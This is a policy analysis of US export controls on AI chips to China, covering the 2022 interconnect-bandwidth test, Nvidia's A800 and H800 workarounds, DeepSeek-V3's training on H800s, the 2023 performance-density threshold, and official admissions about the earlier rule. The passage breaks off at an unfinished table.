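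### What analysts proposed before October 2023

Some of the best-known proposals from outside government were about enforcement. In *How to Enforce The Chip Ban*, Schneider, Fist and Heim (2023) reprinted a June article from Foreign Policy, *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023). They worried that Chinese buyers were smuggling restricted chips or renting them through cloud services, so they proposed that sellers register each controlled chip with BIS and that inspectors check a random sample. They estimated that with 5,000 inspections a year, BIS could be more than 90 per cent confident that nobody was smuggling enough chips for a supercomputer. They did not propose lowering or dropping the interconnect limit, and their inspections would not have affected the A800, which buyers could import legally.

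Shortly before the 2023 rule, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published Gregory Allen's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. The paper was mainly about a Chinese-made smartphone chip and restrictions on chipmaking equipment, parts and expertise, but Allen also considered what would happen if the 2022 thresholds stayed the same. Industry sources expected the capped links to hold back Nvidia's China chips more and more. Chinese companies might eventually prefer Huawei's chips, which are not subject to the cap, even if Huawei's manufacturing technology was older, and any such switch would come sooner under a lower limit.

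SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, came closest to proposing removal. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) listed 20 measures that Western governments could take, without advocating any one of them. One was to limit chips with more than 1,000 TOPS of performance, whatever the speed of their links. Another was to limit chips with more than 25.6 terabits per second (3,200 GB/s) of input and output, even if they do no computing. Either property would be enough to restrict a chip, whereas the 2022 test required both high performance and fast links. The list gave no bit length for the 1,000 TOPS, so it is unclear whether the limit would cover the A100, which is under it at 8 bits but over it at 4.

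Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, anticipated what BIS would do. He suggested in The Economist's *America's commercial sanctions on China could get much worse* that the government might look only at computing power, which he thought simpler than finding a "sweet spot between computing power and interconnect bandwidth". The Economist noted that such a test could also catch the graphics processors used in video games, a market worth $40 billion the year before. Drexel was describing an option, and none of these analysts explicitly recommended removing the interconnect condition.

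### The case for each option

A lower limit would keep the control focused on chips for large clusters, which fits BIS's stated concern with training large models, where link speed matters most. It could still spare most gaming cards without BIS having to decide which market they were intended for. American companies would keep more of their Chinese sales, and Chinese buyers would have less reason to switch to Huawei.

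One argument for dropping the limit rather than lowering it is that manufacturers can easily slow a chip's links to stay just below any limit. Nvidia began selling the A800 in November 2022, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China, called H800*, a month after BIS released the 2022 rule. BIS took a year to respond with a new rule. By July 2023 Intel had also announced an AI chip it could sell in China, the Malay Mail reported.

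Without the interconnect condition, a manufacturer can get below the compute threshold only by giving up computing power, which is what BIS wanted to control. *All In*, an analysis of the 2023 package by the consultancy Rhodium Group, interpreted it as a signal to chip designers not to bother developing high-performance chips for China, because the rules would eventually cover them.

The exemption for slow links could also cover far more powerful chips than the A800. Patel and colleagues described a hypothetical chip that could legally have been sold to China despite having ten times the H100's computing power, five times its memory bandwidth and 500 GB/s of network connections. They wrote that a wafer-scale chip, which occupies a whole silicon wafer, could also have been sold there. Much of the traffic that smaller chips send to one another stays inside such a chip, and the 2022 test counted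 only data entering or leaving the chip. A limit of 400 GB/s would catch the hypothetical chip, but its maker could reduce the links to 390 GB/s and keep all the extra computing power.

### Limits of 400, 200 and 64 GB/s

BIS could have kept the compute threshold of 4,800 and lowered only the bandwidth limit. Each NVLink on the A100 carries 50 GB/s, counting both directions, and the chip's PCIe connection to the server adds 64 GB/s. The table shows which chips each of three lower limits would have covered, and how Nvidia could have adapted the A100 again.

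| Limit | Chips caught | A version of the A100 that would still escape |
|---|---|---|
| 400 GB/s | A100, H100, A800 and H800 | Six NVLinks and PCIe: 300 + 64 = 364 GB/s |
| 200 GB/s | The same four | Two NVLinks and PCIe: 100 + 64 = 164 GB/s |
| 64 GB/s | The same four, and any other chip with enough computing power and a PCIe connection as fast as the A100's | No NVLinks and half-speed PCIe: 32 GB/s |

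If Commerce had lowered the limit to 400 GB/s, Nvidia could have met it the way it met the 2022 limit, by removing NVLinks. The A800 had eight where the A100 had twelve. Removing two more would have produced a chip with a quarter less interconnect bandwidth than the A800 and the same computing power.

Under a 200 GB/s limit, simply slowing an existing chip's links to comply would have been more damaging, because links within a server would be about as slow as links between servers. A designer starting afresh could do better by using nearly the whole allowance for network ports. The limit counts both directions, so a chip just under it could send almost 100 GB/s, whereas Patel and colleagues reported that even in the largest H100 clusters, each chip used only 50 GB/s to reach chips in other servers. A 200 GB/s limit would also still exclude a gaming card whose only fast connection is a 64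 GB/s PCIe link. But if PCIe speeds doubled twice, to 256 GB/s, ordinary cards would exceed the limit even if people used them as before.

Lowering the limit to 64 GB/s would have lost most of the advantage of a narrow control. It would have restricted powerful gaming cards with the same PCIe connection as the A100, so BIS would have needed some exemption for consumer products anyway. Companies could also still have legally sold a chip with the A100's full computing power if its links were very slow. Such a chip would be a poor choice for a large cluster, but it could run any model small enough to fit in its memory.

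All three limits are far above the 1 GB/s cap BIS had suggested for traffic leaving a group of chips.

### What was known about the slowdown by October 2023

BIS's claim that additional chips offered "nearly comparable" training capability depends on how much time slower links add to training. Most of the public evidence in 2023 consisted of estimates. In May, a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2023) cited industry experts who expected the H800 to take 10 to 30 per cent longer than Nvidia's fastest chips on some AI tasks. A 30-day job would then take 33 to 39 days on the same number of H800s. The buyer could make up the time by ordering more H800s, because the 2022 rule did not limit the number.

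The range of 10 to 30 per cent probably came largely from Naveen Rao, chief executive of MosaicML, who gave the same estimate in the report. His company specialised in helping AI models run better on limited hardware, so he knew the problem well but also had a commercial reason to think software could solve it. CSIS later described the current penalty as "reportedly" in the same range, which may be his estimate repeated. In May, Nvidia had not yet started shipping the H800 in high volumes or disclosed its performance. Early reports also differed on the speed of the chip's links. Data Center Dynamics put it at around 300 GB/s, while a specification sheet seen by Reuters gave 400 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100.

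The experts also thought the H800 could double some costs. An unnamed industry source told Reuters that if training took twice as long on a chip, a company would spend $20 million instead of $10 million. The source thought Alibaba or Baidu could manage this. Charlie Chai, a Shanghai-based analyst, said the AI companies he spoke to considered the handicap relatively small.

Tencent estimated that systems using the H800 would cut the training time of its largest AI system from 11 days to four. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Tencent was not comparing the H800 with the unrestricted H100. The estimate shows that a restricted chip could still be a great improvement for a Chinese company, but not how much faster the H100 would have been.

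Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, argued that under the existing limit the gap between the products Nvidia sold in China and those it sold elsewhere would "grow quickly over time", because training requirements were doubling every six to 12 months. The argument is sound in principle, although Nvidia had an interest in persuading officials that the 2022 rule was working.

Suppose one step of training takes 80 milliseconds of arithmetic and then 20 milliseconds of data exchange. If BIS's limit cuts the links' speed by a third, the exchange takes 30 milliseconds and the whole step takes 110 instead of 100. Now suppose the next generation of chips is four times faster at arithmetic. Outside China the links become four times faster too, but the limit keeps the Chinese version's links at their old speed. The last two rows of the table assume that engineers can make the chips compute and exchange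 data at the same time, so the step takes only as long as the slower task.

| | Unrestricted chip | Chip with capped links | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, one task after the other | 100 ms | 110 ms | 10% |
| Next generation, one task after the other | 25 ms | 50 ms | 100% |
| First generation, both tasks at once | 80 ms | 80 ms | None |
| Next generation, both tasks at once | 20 ms | 30 ms | 50% |

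The capped chip falls further behind in both cases, although good engineering delays this. The capped chip still gets faster, and a step that took 110 milliseconds takes 50 on the new version. Tencent could therefore be right to expect a large gain from the H800, even though Nvidia was right that the gap would grow.

How soon the limit would matter depended on software and on the models companies chose to train. Rao told Reuters that engineers could get around the slower links with better algorithms, and that he did not expect the links to be a barrier for "like 10 years". Cade Daniel, a software engineer at Anyscale, which helps other companies do AI work, said the restriction would have had much more effect if the industry still expected models to keep getting bigger. Patel and colleagues wrote that 400 GB/s was "not restrictive" for most ways of dividing a model among chips.

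On the public evidence, "nearly comparable" fairly described a 10 per cent delay but was generous for a 30 per cent delay.

### How DeepSeek trained a large model on H800s

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gave a much more detailed account of training on the H800. It describes a model with 671 billion parameters trained on 2,048 H800s. The main stage of training used 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) and took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on that cluster. On DeepSeek's own tests, the finished model performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time.

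DeepSeek put the cost of the full training at $5.576 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so it's a poor guide to what the company spent learning to train with slower links.

The model's design made the links especially important. DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, called experts. It selects 8 of 256 experts for each token, and one more handles every token. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so the chips continually had to send tokens to one another and collect the results. This exchange took about as long as the computation, so if the chips had done one after the other, they would have spent about half their time waiting.

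DeepSeek's main remedy was a schedule called DualPipe, which pairs two batches of work, one going forwards through the model and one going backwards to calculate corrections. While the chips compute for one batch, they exchange data for the other. DeepSeek wrote that the exchange could happen entirely during computation, though each chip had to hold two copies of its share of the model's parameters.

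The engineers also reduced the data sent over the slowest connections, which were those between servers. Each H800 server had eight network cards, one per chip, and each card could send 50 GB/s to other servers. Links within a server achieved about 160 GB/s in each direction. DeepSeek therefore restricted each token to experts in at most four servers. A chip sent the token once to each server, and the faster internal links passed it on to the right chips there. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adds that sending tokens in an 8-bit format instead of a 16-bit one halved outgoing traffic.

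All this used part of the chips' computing power. According to Zhao and colleagues, up to 20 of the processing blocks on each H800 handled communication during training, which left fewer for arithmetic. DeepSeek also had to write its own communication software, partly in instructions close to the hardware level.

Much of this effort was not due to the 600 GB/s limit. Nvidia had cut the links within a server from 900 to 400 GB/s, but the heavy traffic that DualPipe was meant to hide was between servers. There, each chip had the same 50 GB/s that Patel and colleagues reported for large H100 clusters. A company training the same model on H100s with the same network would have faced much the same problem.

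The slower internal links had capacity to spare. They were 3.2 times as fast as the network cards, so they could pass each token to an average of 3.2 experts per server without causing extra delay. Each token could therefore reach about 13 experts across four servers, and DeepSeek-V3 used only eight per token.

Nvidia's cut most clearly affected tensor parallelism, a technique that splits each layer's calculations among several chips. The chips then have to combine their partial results within every layer. Zhao and colleagues wrote that they avoided tensor parallelism in training because the H800's limited links made it inefficient. Patel and colleagues, however, had named eight-way tensor parallelism among the methods for which 400 GB/s was enough. DeepSeek's engineers had used the chip, so their account deserves more weight, at least for models like theirs. Without tensor parallelism, they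 had to save memory in other ways, such as recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

### Delay, cost and the ability to train

DeepSeek trained a competitive model on H800s, so links of 400 GB/s did not prevent a skilled company from doing so. The time it lost is unknown because DeepSeek published no run of the same model on H100s. The 10 to 30 per cent estimate therefore remains unconfirmed, and the extra cost is equally uncertain. The engineering effort was considerable, but DeepSeek released its communication software publicly, so later H800 users could avoid some of that work.

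DeepSeek's results also can't show how well H800s would have worked in clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips, which other companies were using. Zhao and colleagues wrote that their network could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000. They did not say which constraints.

With these reservations, the DeepSeek papers support BIS's judgement that slower links left Chinese companies with most of the training capability BIS wanted to deny them. BIS could not have relied on the papers, which appeared more than a year after it wrote the rule. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* later concluded that DeepSeek's success partly reflected failures in how the US had implemented its earlier controls.

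The papers also allow a rough estimate of how lower limits would have affected this model. If Nvidia had responded to a limit of 400 GB/s with internal links of 300 GB/s, and actual speeds had fallen in proportion, the links could have served about 2.4 experts per server. Over four servers that is between nine and ten, still more than the eight DeepSeek needed, so a limit of 400 GB/s would probably not have stopped it from using the same method.

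A limit of 200 GB/s would have been harder to work around. With internal links of 100 GB/s, the same calculation gives 0.8 experts per server, or about three across four servers. DeepSeek would have had to redesign the model or accept a long delay. But a chip built from the start with nearly 200 GB/s of network ports might have avoided the problem. It could send data to other servers twice as fast as DeepSeek's chips did, so sending a token separately to eight experts would take about as long as sending it to four servers took DeepSeek. The buyer would need a faster and more expensive network, and developing such a chip would take a manufacturer far longer than it took Nvidia to slow the A100's links.

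A low enough bandwidth limit might also have made models slower to use after training. Zhao and colleagues calculated that with connections of 50 GB/s between chips, DeepSeek-V3 could produce at most about 67 tokens per second for a user. With 900 GB/s between 72 chips, the theoretical maximum was about 1,200. These are idealised figures that nobody had tested, and the gap between the two bandwidths is much larger than the one between the H800 and the H100.

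A limit around 200 GB/s was therefore a serious alternative to removing the test. It would have covered the A800 and H800 but not the gaming cards of the time, and it would have made large-scale training on the next round of slowed chips much harder. But it still would not have limited the computing power of a chip with slow links, which was a good reason to drop the condition for an agency that wanted to control computing power itself.

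## Whether performance density stops smaller chips being combined

A limit on each chip's computing power does not limit how many chips a buyer can order. If BIS had removed the interconnect condition in 2023 and changed nothing else, a manufacturer could have sold China a chip with a TPP of 4,799, just below the compute threshold, and links of any speed. A Chinese company that wanted the computing power of 1,000 A100s, which have a TPP of 4,992 each, would have needed 1,041 of these chips. BIS added the performance density test to prevent such purchases.

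### How buyers could combine smaller chips

Companies train large models on many chips at once, so a buyer limited to chips half as powerful can order twice as many. Training will take about as long as before if the chips exchange data quickly enough. A limit on each chip therefore achieves little unless the extra chips are hard to buy, house or connect.

The interconnect condition had partly dealt with this problem. Chips with slow links work poorly together in a large cluster, and under the 2022 rule Nvidia could sell China the A100's full computing power only if it slowed the links. But the condition did not restrict weaker chips, because any chip that scored below 4,800 was outside 3A090 regardless of link speed. Nvidia had no need to use that gap while it could comply by slowing the links. Once BIS removed the condition, the obvious product for China became a smaller chip with full-speed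 links, which would work well in combination. BIS needed another parameter to cover such chips.

The official's remark about "chiplet workarounds", which Export Compliance Daily reported from the press call, could refer to two ways of combining silicon, and the density test affects them differently. A manufacturer can join chiplets a few millimetres apart inside one package, or a cluster builder can connect finished chips through circuit boards, cables and switches.

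BIS did not need the density test to control a finished package of chiplets. Exporters add up the TPP of every processing unit in the package, so three chiplets with a TPP of 1,664 each make a chip with a TPP of 4,992, over the compute threshold. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, noted in its guide to the 2023 rule that the controls had treated chiplets this way since October 2022. It thought the same was true of separately packaged chips on one circuit board, because the regulations define "integrated circuit" very broadly. This second reading is harder to reconcile with BIS's statement in the preamble that 3A090 depends on the performance of a single chip.

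The density test matters more when a manufacturer exports the chiplets before they are packaged. A Chinese company might order small dies from TSMC and join them in China. Rhodium Group noted that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and packaging companies such as JCET were working on chiplet designs to make up for their older equipment. Each die has a lower TPP than the finished package, so a compute threshold of 4,800 could miss all of them. The density test would catch dies as dense as the A100 if each had a TPP of at least 1,600. The official's remark was accurate if it referred to this case.

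Enforcement would still be difficult. CSET found that chip factories cannot screen incoming designs for TPP or density and rely mainly on what the customer tells them. In the 2023 rule, BIS gave them a simpler warning sign, a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The A100 has about 54 billion transistors, so a chip a third of its size would have only about 18 billion, and a factory might not suspect a problem unless it knew what the customer planned to build.

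BIS's other controls on computers do little to stop separate chips being combined. Entry 4A090 covers a server only if at least one of its chips exceeds the limit by itself, so it doesn't cover a server full of chips under the limit, whatever their combined computing power.

Two other controls take account of combined power. Entry 4A003.g covers equipment designed to join computers together at more than 2 GB/s per link, but it leaves out internal connections and network controllers, which probably excludes much of the equipment in an AI cluster. BIS also requires a licence for chips if the exporter knows they are going into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defines a supercomputer by its total computing power within a given space, so a large cluster of small chips could qualify. But the control depends on what the exporter knows about the buyer's plans.

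### What happens when a manufacturer divides an A100

Dividing a chip into equal pieces reduces TPP and die area in the same proportion, so the half-size A100 has the same performance density as the whole chip. Making chips smaller therefore helps them fall below a compute threshold but not a density threshold.

| Number of pieces | TPP of each | Die area of each | Density | Position under the 2023 test | Pieces needed to equal 1,000 A100s |
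|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a whole A100) | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.04 | Upper tier | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2,496 | 413 mm² | 6.04 | Upper tier | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1,664 | 275 mm² | 6.04 | Upper tier | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1,248 | 207 mm² | 6.04 | Outside 3A090 | 4,000 |

These figures apply if the pieces are for data centres. The halves and thirds are well below the compute threshold, but their density of 6.04 keeps them in the upper tier. The quarters have the same density but are not controlled, because BIS applies the density test only to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more.

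In practice, each piece of a divided chip needs its own connections to memory and to other chips, which take up silicon without adding any TPP. The A100's density is only just above the 5.92 threshold, so if each third of the chip grew from 275 to just over 281 mm², it would drop into the lower tier. The notification procedure therefore has to deal with chips that only just escape the upper tier.

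### Why BIS chose 5.92

BIS did not explain why it chose 5.92 as the threshold in the 2023 rule. Rhodium Group observed that it is just below the A100's density of 6.04, and the splitting calculation suggests why. If BIS had set the threshold at 6.1, a manufacturer could have cut the A100 in two and sold both halves without meeting the upper-tier test. To restrict pieces of the A100, BIS had to set the threshold no higher than the A100's density.

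The other density thresholds in 3A090, 1.6 and 3.2, are round numbers, which also suggests that BIS fitted 5.92 to a particular chip. But the exact figure doesn't obviously follow from the A100's published specifications. Dividing the compute threshold of 4,800 by the A100's die area gives 5.81. BIS may have used another chip as well, or left a small margin.

Because the threshold is 5.92 rather than 5.81, an A100 slowed by 4 per cent, to a TPP of 4,799 and a density of 5.81, would fall in the lower tier. Nvidia could then try to sell it to China under the notification exception. Rhodium Group called this tier a grey zone, where a chipmaker would have to consider the risk that BIS would change the thresholds once it saw how the industry was getting around them.

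CSET offered a second explanation for using density. It thought officials probably wanted to lower the compute threshold to 1,600, but that alone would have restricted discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips, which they did not want to control. More advanced designs and manufacturing processes fit more computing power into the same area, so density roughly indicates how advanced a chip is.

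Nvidia's V100, the data-centre chip that came before the A100, performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second on an 815 mm² die, which gives it a TPP of 2,000 and a performance density of 2.45. A simple TPP threshold of 1,600 would have restricted it. The 2023 version of 3A090 does not, because it covers chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 only if their density is at least 3.2.

### Designs that stay outside 3A090

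A manufacturer that wants to avoid even the lower tier can make its chips weaker or less dense. The table lists three designs that fall just outside 3A090 and how many of each a buyer would need to equal 1,000 A100s.

| Design | TPP | Die area | Chips needed | Total silicon, compared with 1,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As dense as the A100, but just below the 1,600 floor | 1,599 | 265 mm² | 3,122 | The same |
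| Density just below 3.2 | 2,399 | 750 mm² | 2,081 | 1.9 times as much |
| Density just below 1.6 | 4,799 | 3,000 mm² | 1,041 | 3.8 times as much |

Without the density test, the buyer could have had the 1,041 chips on about as much silicon as the A100s use, but the test makes a buyer who wants few chips pay for almost four times that much. The last design would also need several dies in one package, because the A100's 826 mm² die is already close to the largest that standard equipment can print in one piece.

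The middle design is more practical. A manufacturer could switch off part of a large die, which lowers the TPP but not the area. Nvidia later did roughly this to keep its H20 chip for China outside the entry. The added silicon can also be useful. According to CSET, Assistant Secretary Thea Kendler said in a briefing on 6 November 2023 that exporters should count the whole area of a logic die, including its caches, which are small, fast memories next to the processing units. Enlarging the caches therefore lowers a chip's performance density, and it also reduces how often the chip has to fetch data from slower memory.

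The first design in the table uses no extra silicon, and small dies are cheaper to manufacture than large ones. Rhodium Group illustrated this with a wafer that has 20 random defects, each of which ruins one die. The wafer holds 66 A100 dies, so 46, or 70 per cent, work. The same wafer holds about 600 of the much smaller iPhone 11 processors, and 97 per cent of those work. If a manufacturer split the A100 design into four equal dies, the wafer would hold at least 264, of which 244 would work. Those would have the computing power of 61 A100s, a third more than the 46 full-size dies. The real advantage is probably smaller, because manufacturers can often rescue a faulty large die by switching off the damaged part.

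BIS also placed no limit on density below the floor. On a manufacturing process that achieves a density of 20, a chip with a TPP of 1,599 would need 80 mm² of silicon, less than an iPhone processor uses. As manufacturing improves, chips just under the floor will become smaller and cheaper, but they will also fall further behind the best chips elsewhere because the floor is fixed. A buyer needs just over three of them to match an A100, but would need ten to match a chip with a TPP of 16,000.

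A buyer could also combine chips made with older manufacturing processes, which produce less dense chips. About two and a half V100s have the computing power of one A100, and BIS did not restrict the V100 under 3A090. Nvidia rates the V100 at up to 300 watts and the A100 at up to 400, so the buyer would use up to about 750 watts to match one A100. BIS accepted this gap when it chose to measure density, because closing the gap would have required restricting many obsolete chips.

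Performance density cannot be meaningfully calculated for a chip built entirely from flat transistors, which CSET's guide places before roughly the 16-nanometre generation. The formula divides TPP by applicable die area, which is zero for such a chip.

### The cost of using more chips

These designs are a serious way around the controls only if using more chips doesn't make a cluster much harder to run. A cluster of 1,000 A100s with eight chips in each server needs 125 servers. Replacing them with 4,000 quarter-size chips, also eight to a server, would take 500 servers, four times as many network connections, and more cables, switches and floor space. Some data that moves within one A100 would also have to travel between the smaller chips.

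That travel takes time and electricity. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, wrote that every additional inch of copper or optical cable leaves AI processors idle for longer and wastes more power. It warned of a substantial penalty for spreading processors across several racks, which is one reason designers pack them closely together.

Better design could reduce the penalty. *Good things come in small packages* (2025) proposes replacing large AI chips with closely connected groups of small ones, each with a single die, partly because the largest chips had run into packaging and cooling problems. It lists advantages including cheaper manufacturing, lighter cooling and more bandwidth for each unit of computing power. Bandwidth improves partly because chips send much of their data out through the edges of the die, and cutting a square die into four smaller squares doubles the total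 length of edge. The proposal depends on very fast links between the chips, but a chip with a TPP below 1,600 can have links of any speed without falling under 3A090.

As far as is publicly known, no company had trained a leading model on such chips when BIS wrote the rule, so the size of the penalty is uncertain. DeepSeek's later work with the H800 suggests that skilled engineers can hide a good deal of communication delay, but DeepSeek used 2,048 powerful chips rather than several times as many weak ones.

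BIS itself seems to have regarded combining smaller chips as a matter of cost. It described the chips in its lower tier as less powerful, but still usable for training large-scale AI "by a sufficiently well-resourced actor". China's government and its largest technology companies plainly have the resources. BIS therefore overstated the effect of a density parameter when it wrote in the preamble that it "prevents" buyers from combining smaller chips. Above a TPP of 1,600, the parameter makes combining chips more expensive by requiring either a licence or more silicon. Below 1,600 it has no effect, and BIS has to rely on the difficulty of connecting so many chips.

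That difficulty is real and probably made 1,600 a reasonable floor in 2023. A lower floor would have covered many more ordinary chips. But the argument for the floor depends on communication between chips being slow and costly, and BIS had just removed communication between chips from the test.

### Objections to the density threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public how it could refine 3A090 to cover only the chips that raised concerns about training large AI systems. In December, it extended the comment deadline by a month, to 17 January 2024 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). BIS's Federal Register record for the rule listed 41 comments by mid-February.

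The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) objected to BIS using density to decide which chips qualify for the notification exception. A data-centre chip with a TPP below 4,800 can use the exception only if its density is below 5.92. The association could see no "national-security-based or other logical reason" for this. It pointed out that BIS had already exempted non-data-centre chips below 4,800 entirely, and argued that BIS must therefore consider such chips less powerful. It wanted the exception to cover every data-centre chip below 4,800, whatever its density.

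BIS's stated reason was that buyers could combine small, dense chips, and the association did not address it in this part of its letter. The association's proposal would have let exporters use the notification procedure for halves and thirds of an A100, although BIS could still have refused particular shipments.

The association had a point about chips near the threshold, though. The slowed A100, with a TPP of 4,799 on 826 mm², can use the exception, but a third of an A100, with a TPP of 1,664 on 275 mm², cannot. Three of the smaller chips have only 4 per cent more computing power than the slowed A100, from the same amount of silicon, and the buyer has to connect three chips instead of one. The slowed A100 is therefore at least as worrying as a building block for large clusters, so concern about combining chips does not by itself explain why BIS treated it more leniently.

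CSET's explanation works better for chips well above the threshold. A chip with a TPP of 4,799 and a density of 20 needs only 240 mm² of silicon and probably uses much less electricity than an older chip with the same TPP, so a buyer could afford far more of them. BIS had good reason to treat that chip more strictly than a slowed A100, even though both have the same computing power.

BIS does not appear to have answered the association's objection publicly. When it corrected the rule in April 2024, it kept the threshold of 5.92 and did not extend the exception to denser data-centre chips.

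The association suggested that BIS discuss more specific technical parameters with its advisory committees, but did not propose a different density figure. It also asked for a general exclusion for chips sold to the public through ordinary retail channels. It was wary of BIS's idea of building communication limits into the hardware, which would address aggregation more directly than density does. It warned that foreign customers might avoid American chips with such features for fear that the US government could use them for surveillance.

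The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) did not dispute the density test either. The council was more concerned about the meaning of "use in data centers", and asked BIS to define it by the processor's technical parameters. The comment's printed date of January 2023 must be a mistake for January 2024.

Under that definition, a gaming chip with a TPP of 4,000 and a density of 10 is outside 3A090, yet a buyer could still put thousands of these chips in a data centre. This is unattractive mainly because gaming cards usually lack fast links to one another. CSET expected BIS and exporters' lawyers to look for data-centre features, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, when they classified a chip. Adding fast links to a gaming chip might therefore bring it under 3A090.

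## What officials conceded about the 2022 limit

Officials admitted in October 2023 that the 2022 test had missed chips they wanted to restrict. But when they explained the new rule, they did not say that the 600 GB/s limit had been too high or that interconnect bandwidth had been the wrong thing to measure.

### The admission in the preamble

The most authoritative admission came from BIS in the preamble to the 2023 rule, which is the agency's formal explanation of it. BIS wrote that some chips below the 2022 parameters were "still useful" for training AI with military applications. It acknowledged that the test had missed these chips but did not say which part of the test was at fault.

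BIS also wrote that it had "learned" after the 2022 controls took effect that additional chips offered nearly comparable training capability. The word "learned" suggests that BIS did not know in 2022 how useful such chips would be, rather than that it knew and left them on the market anyway. But one verb is weak evidence, and BIS did not say which chips it meant.

BIS admitted errors elsewhere in the same document. One commenter pointed out that the 2022 rule had placed an extra national security control on certain computer technology, which created new licence requirements for every country except Canada. BIS agreed that this control "was not intended" and removed it. It also agreed that its method of counting operations was ambiguous.

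BIS described the 2023 package generally as "correcting and clarifying" the controls, but it wrote that the new paragraphs on chip parameters "expand the scope of control". It therefore presented the change to the chip test as widening the controls rather than fixing a drafting error.

### Loopholes and technical developments

On the press call of 16 October 2023, an unnamed senior official gave both "closing loopholes" and new "technical developments" as reasons for the update. Only the first reason implies that the rule was flawed from the day it took effect, since later technical developments can make a sound rule inadequate.

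The A800 was a loophole in the sense that slowing the A100's links required no technical advance. On the day the rule was released, an unnamed senior official said the tighter controls would target the A800 and H800, according to a Bloomberg report in Stars and Stripes (2023). The department therefore wanted to restrict two chips that its own test had allowed.

Both an anonymous official and the Bureau of Industry and Security used the word "loophole". The bureau wrote in its press release of 17 October that the updates were necessary to "close loopholes". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said there that they would "further shut off pathways to evade our restrictions".

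Her wording partly blames the companies, but those that sold the A800 were obeying the 2022 rule. BIS made a similar point in the preamble. When a commenter argued that companies' own compliance programmes reduced the need for more controls, BIS answered that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written". The fault was in the 2022 rule, which allowed companies to supply what the government wanted to withhold.

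BIS also changed the control in a way that suggests it had learned from the A800. Under the 2022 rule, manufacturers could usually sell chips just below the bandwidth limit to China without telling BIS. Data-centre chips just below the new upper tier usually have to go through the notification procedure. According to Export Compliance Daily, an unnamed official on the press call described these as "gray-zone" chips and said the procedure should be faster than applying for a licence.

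CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, an outside analysis, described the grey zone as covering chips that fall below the technical threshold but "contravene the original intention of the rule". It attributed the zone largely to chips like the A800 and H800. The A800 is in the upper tier, so the notification procedure can only be for its successors. By creating that procedure, BIS accepted that manufacturers would design chips to fall just below whatever limit it set.

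### "At least annually" and "the very next day"

Raimondo, speaking on the record on the press call, said the administration planned to update the rules "at least annually" to keep pace with innovation and deal with attempts at circumvention. This was a concession that the department no longer expected any set of fixed thresholds to last much longer than a year.

Raimondo's promise also implied mainly tighter controls. She said officials would adjust to advances that "materially create new national security risks". As Export Compliance Daily reported it, she did not promise to raise a threshold that had become too strict, which was the Semiconductor Industry Association's concern.

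Nvidia needed only about a month to start selling the A800, so a yearly update is slow by comparison. If BIS revised its limits every October and a manufacturer again needed a month to comply, it could sell the new chip for 11 months of every year. It would have less time to sell it if compliance required a new design instead of slower links.

Raimondo promised a much faster response on 2 December 2023, at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. Fortune (2023) reported that she warned companies that if they redesign a chip "around a particular cut line" and it still enables China to do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." She said "Such is life" about the lost revenue, which she acknowledged had made some chip executives in the audience "a little cranky."

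The Economist's *Why America's controls on sales of AI tech to China are so leaky* called the warning "bombastic". BIS took almost a year to restrict the A800, which is a good reason to agree.

BIS may have had a quicker option, because it can notify a company by "is informed" letter that it needs a licence for a particular product. A questioner at a BIS briefing in October 2022 said that Nvidia and AMD, a rival chipmaker, had received such letters several weeks earlier and had publicly named the A100 and H100 among the affected chips. Kendler, the head of export administration at BIS, declined to comment on specific letters. If BIS could restrict the A100 by letter, it could probably have restricted the A800 the same way soon after the chip appeared. The delay suggests that officials did not at first consider the A800 a serious problem, although they may have had other reasons to wait, such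 as consultations with allies.

Raimondo also wanted the department to reach an understanding with industry about the national security goal, according to Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China*. She was in effect asking companies to respect the rule's purpose as well as its thresholds. That is hard to reconcile with a test based on published numbers, which companies value because they can know in advance what they may sell.

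### Kendler's briefing of 6 November 2023

Kendler gave a fuller public account of the new rule than any other named official. The trade newsletter WTTL published edited excerpts of her briefing, in which she said the updates kept the controls "effective and narrowly targeted" and that "our policy intent has not changed at all".

Taken literally, this is close to an admission that the interconnect condition was flawed. If BIS had the same goal in 2023 as in 2022, it dropped the condition either because the condition had served that goal badly or because circumstances had changed. Kendler mentioned one change, "massive" advances in frontier AI (the most capable models), but she did not connect it to the interconnect condition, at least in the published excerpts.

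She was more candid about a weakness in the new test. "Our current controls focus on limiting the capabilities of individual chips," she said, but buyers could also get the capabilities BIS feared "by networking many such chips together". She asked the public to propose technical ways to put hard limits on the number of chips in a network. BIS had made this problem more pressing by removing the interconnect condition.

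A law firm's account on JD Supra described the briefing as offering context but no substantive updates to the October announcements.

### The number, the parameter and the technology

Officials could have admitted any of three things about what went wrong with the 2022 limit. The table shows the closest that BIS or a named official came to admitting each one in October 2023.

| Possible admission | Closest official statement | Explicit? |
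|---|---|---|
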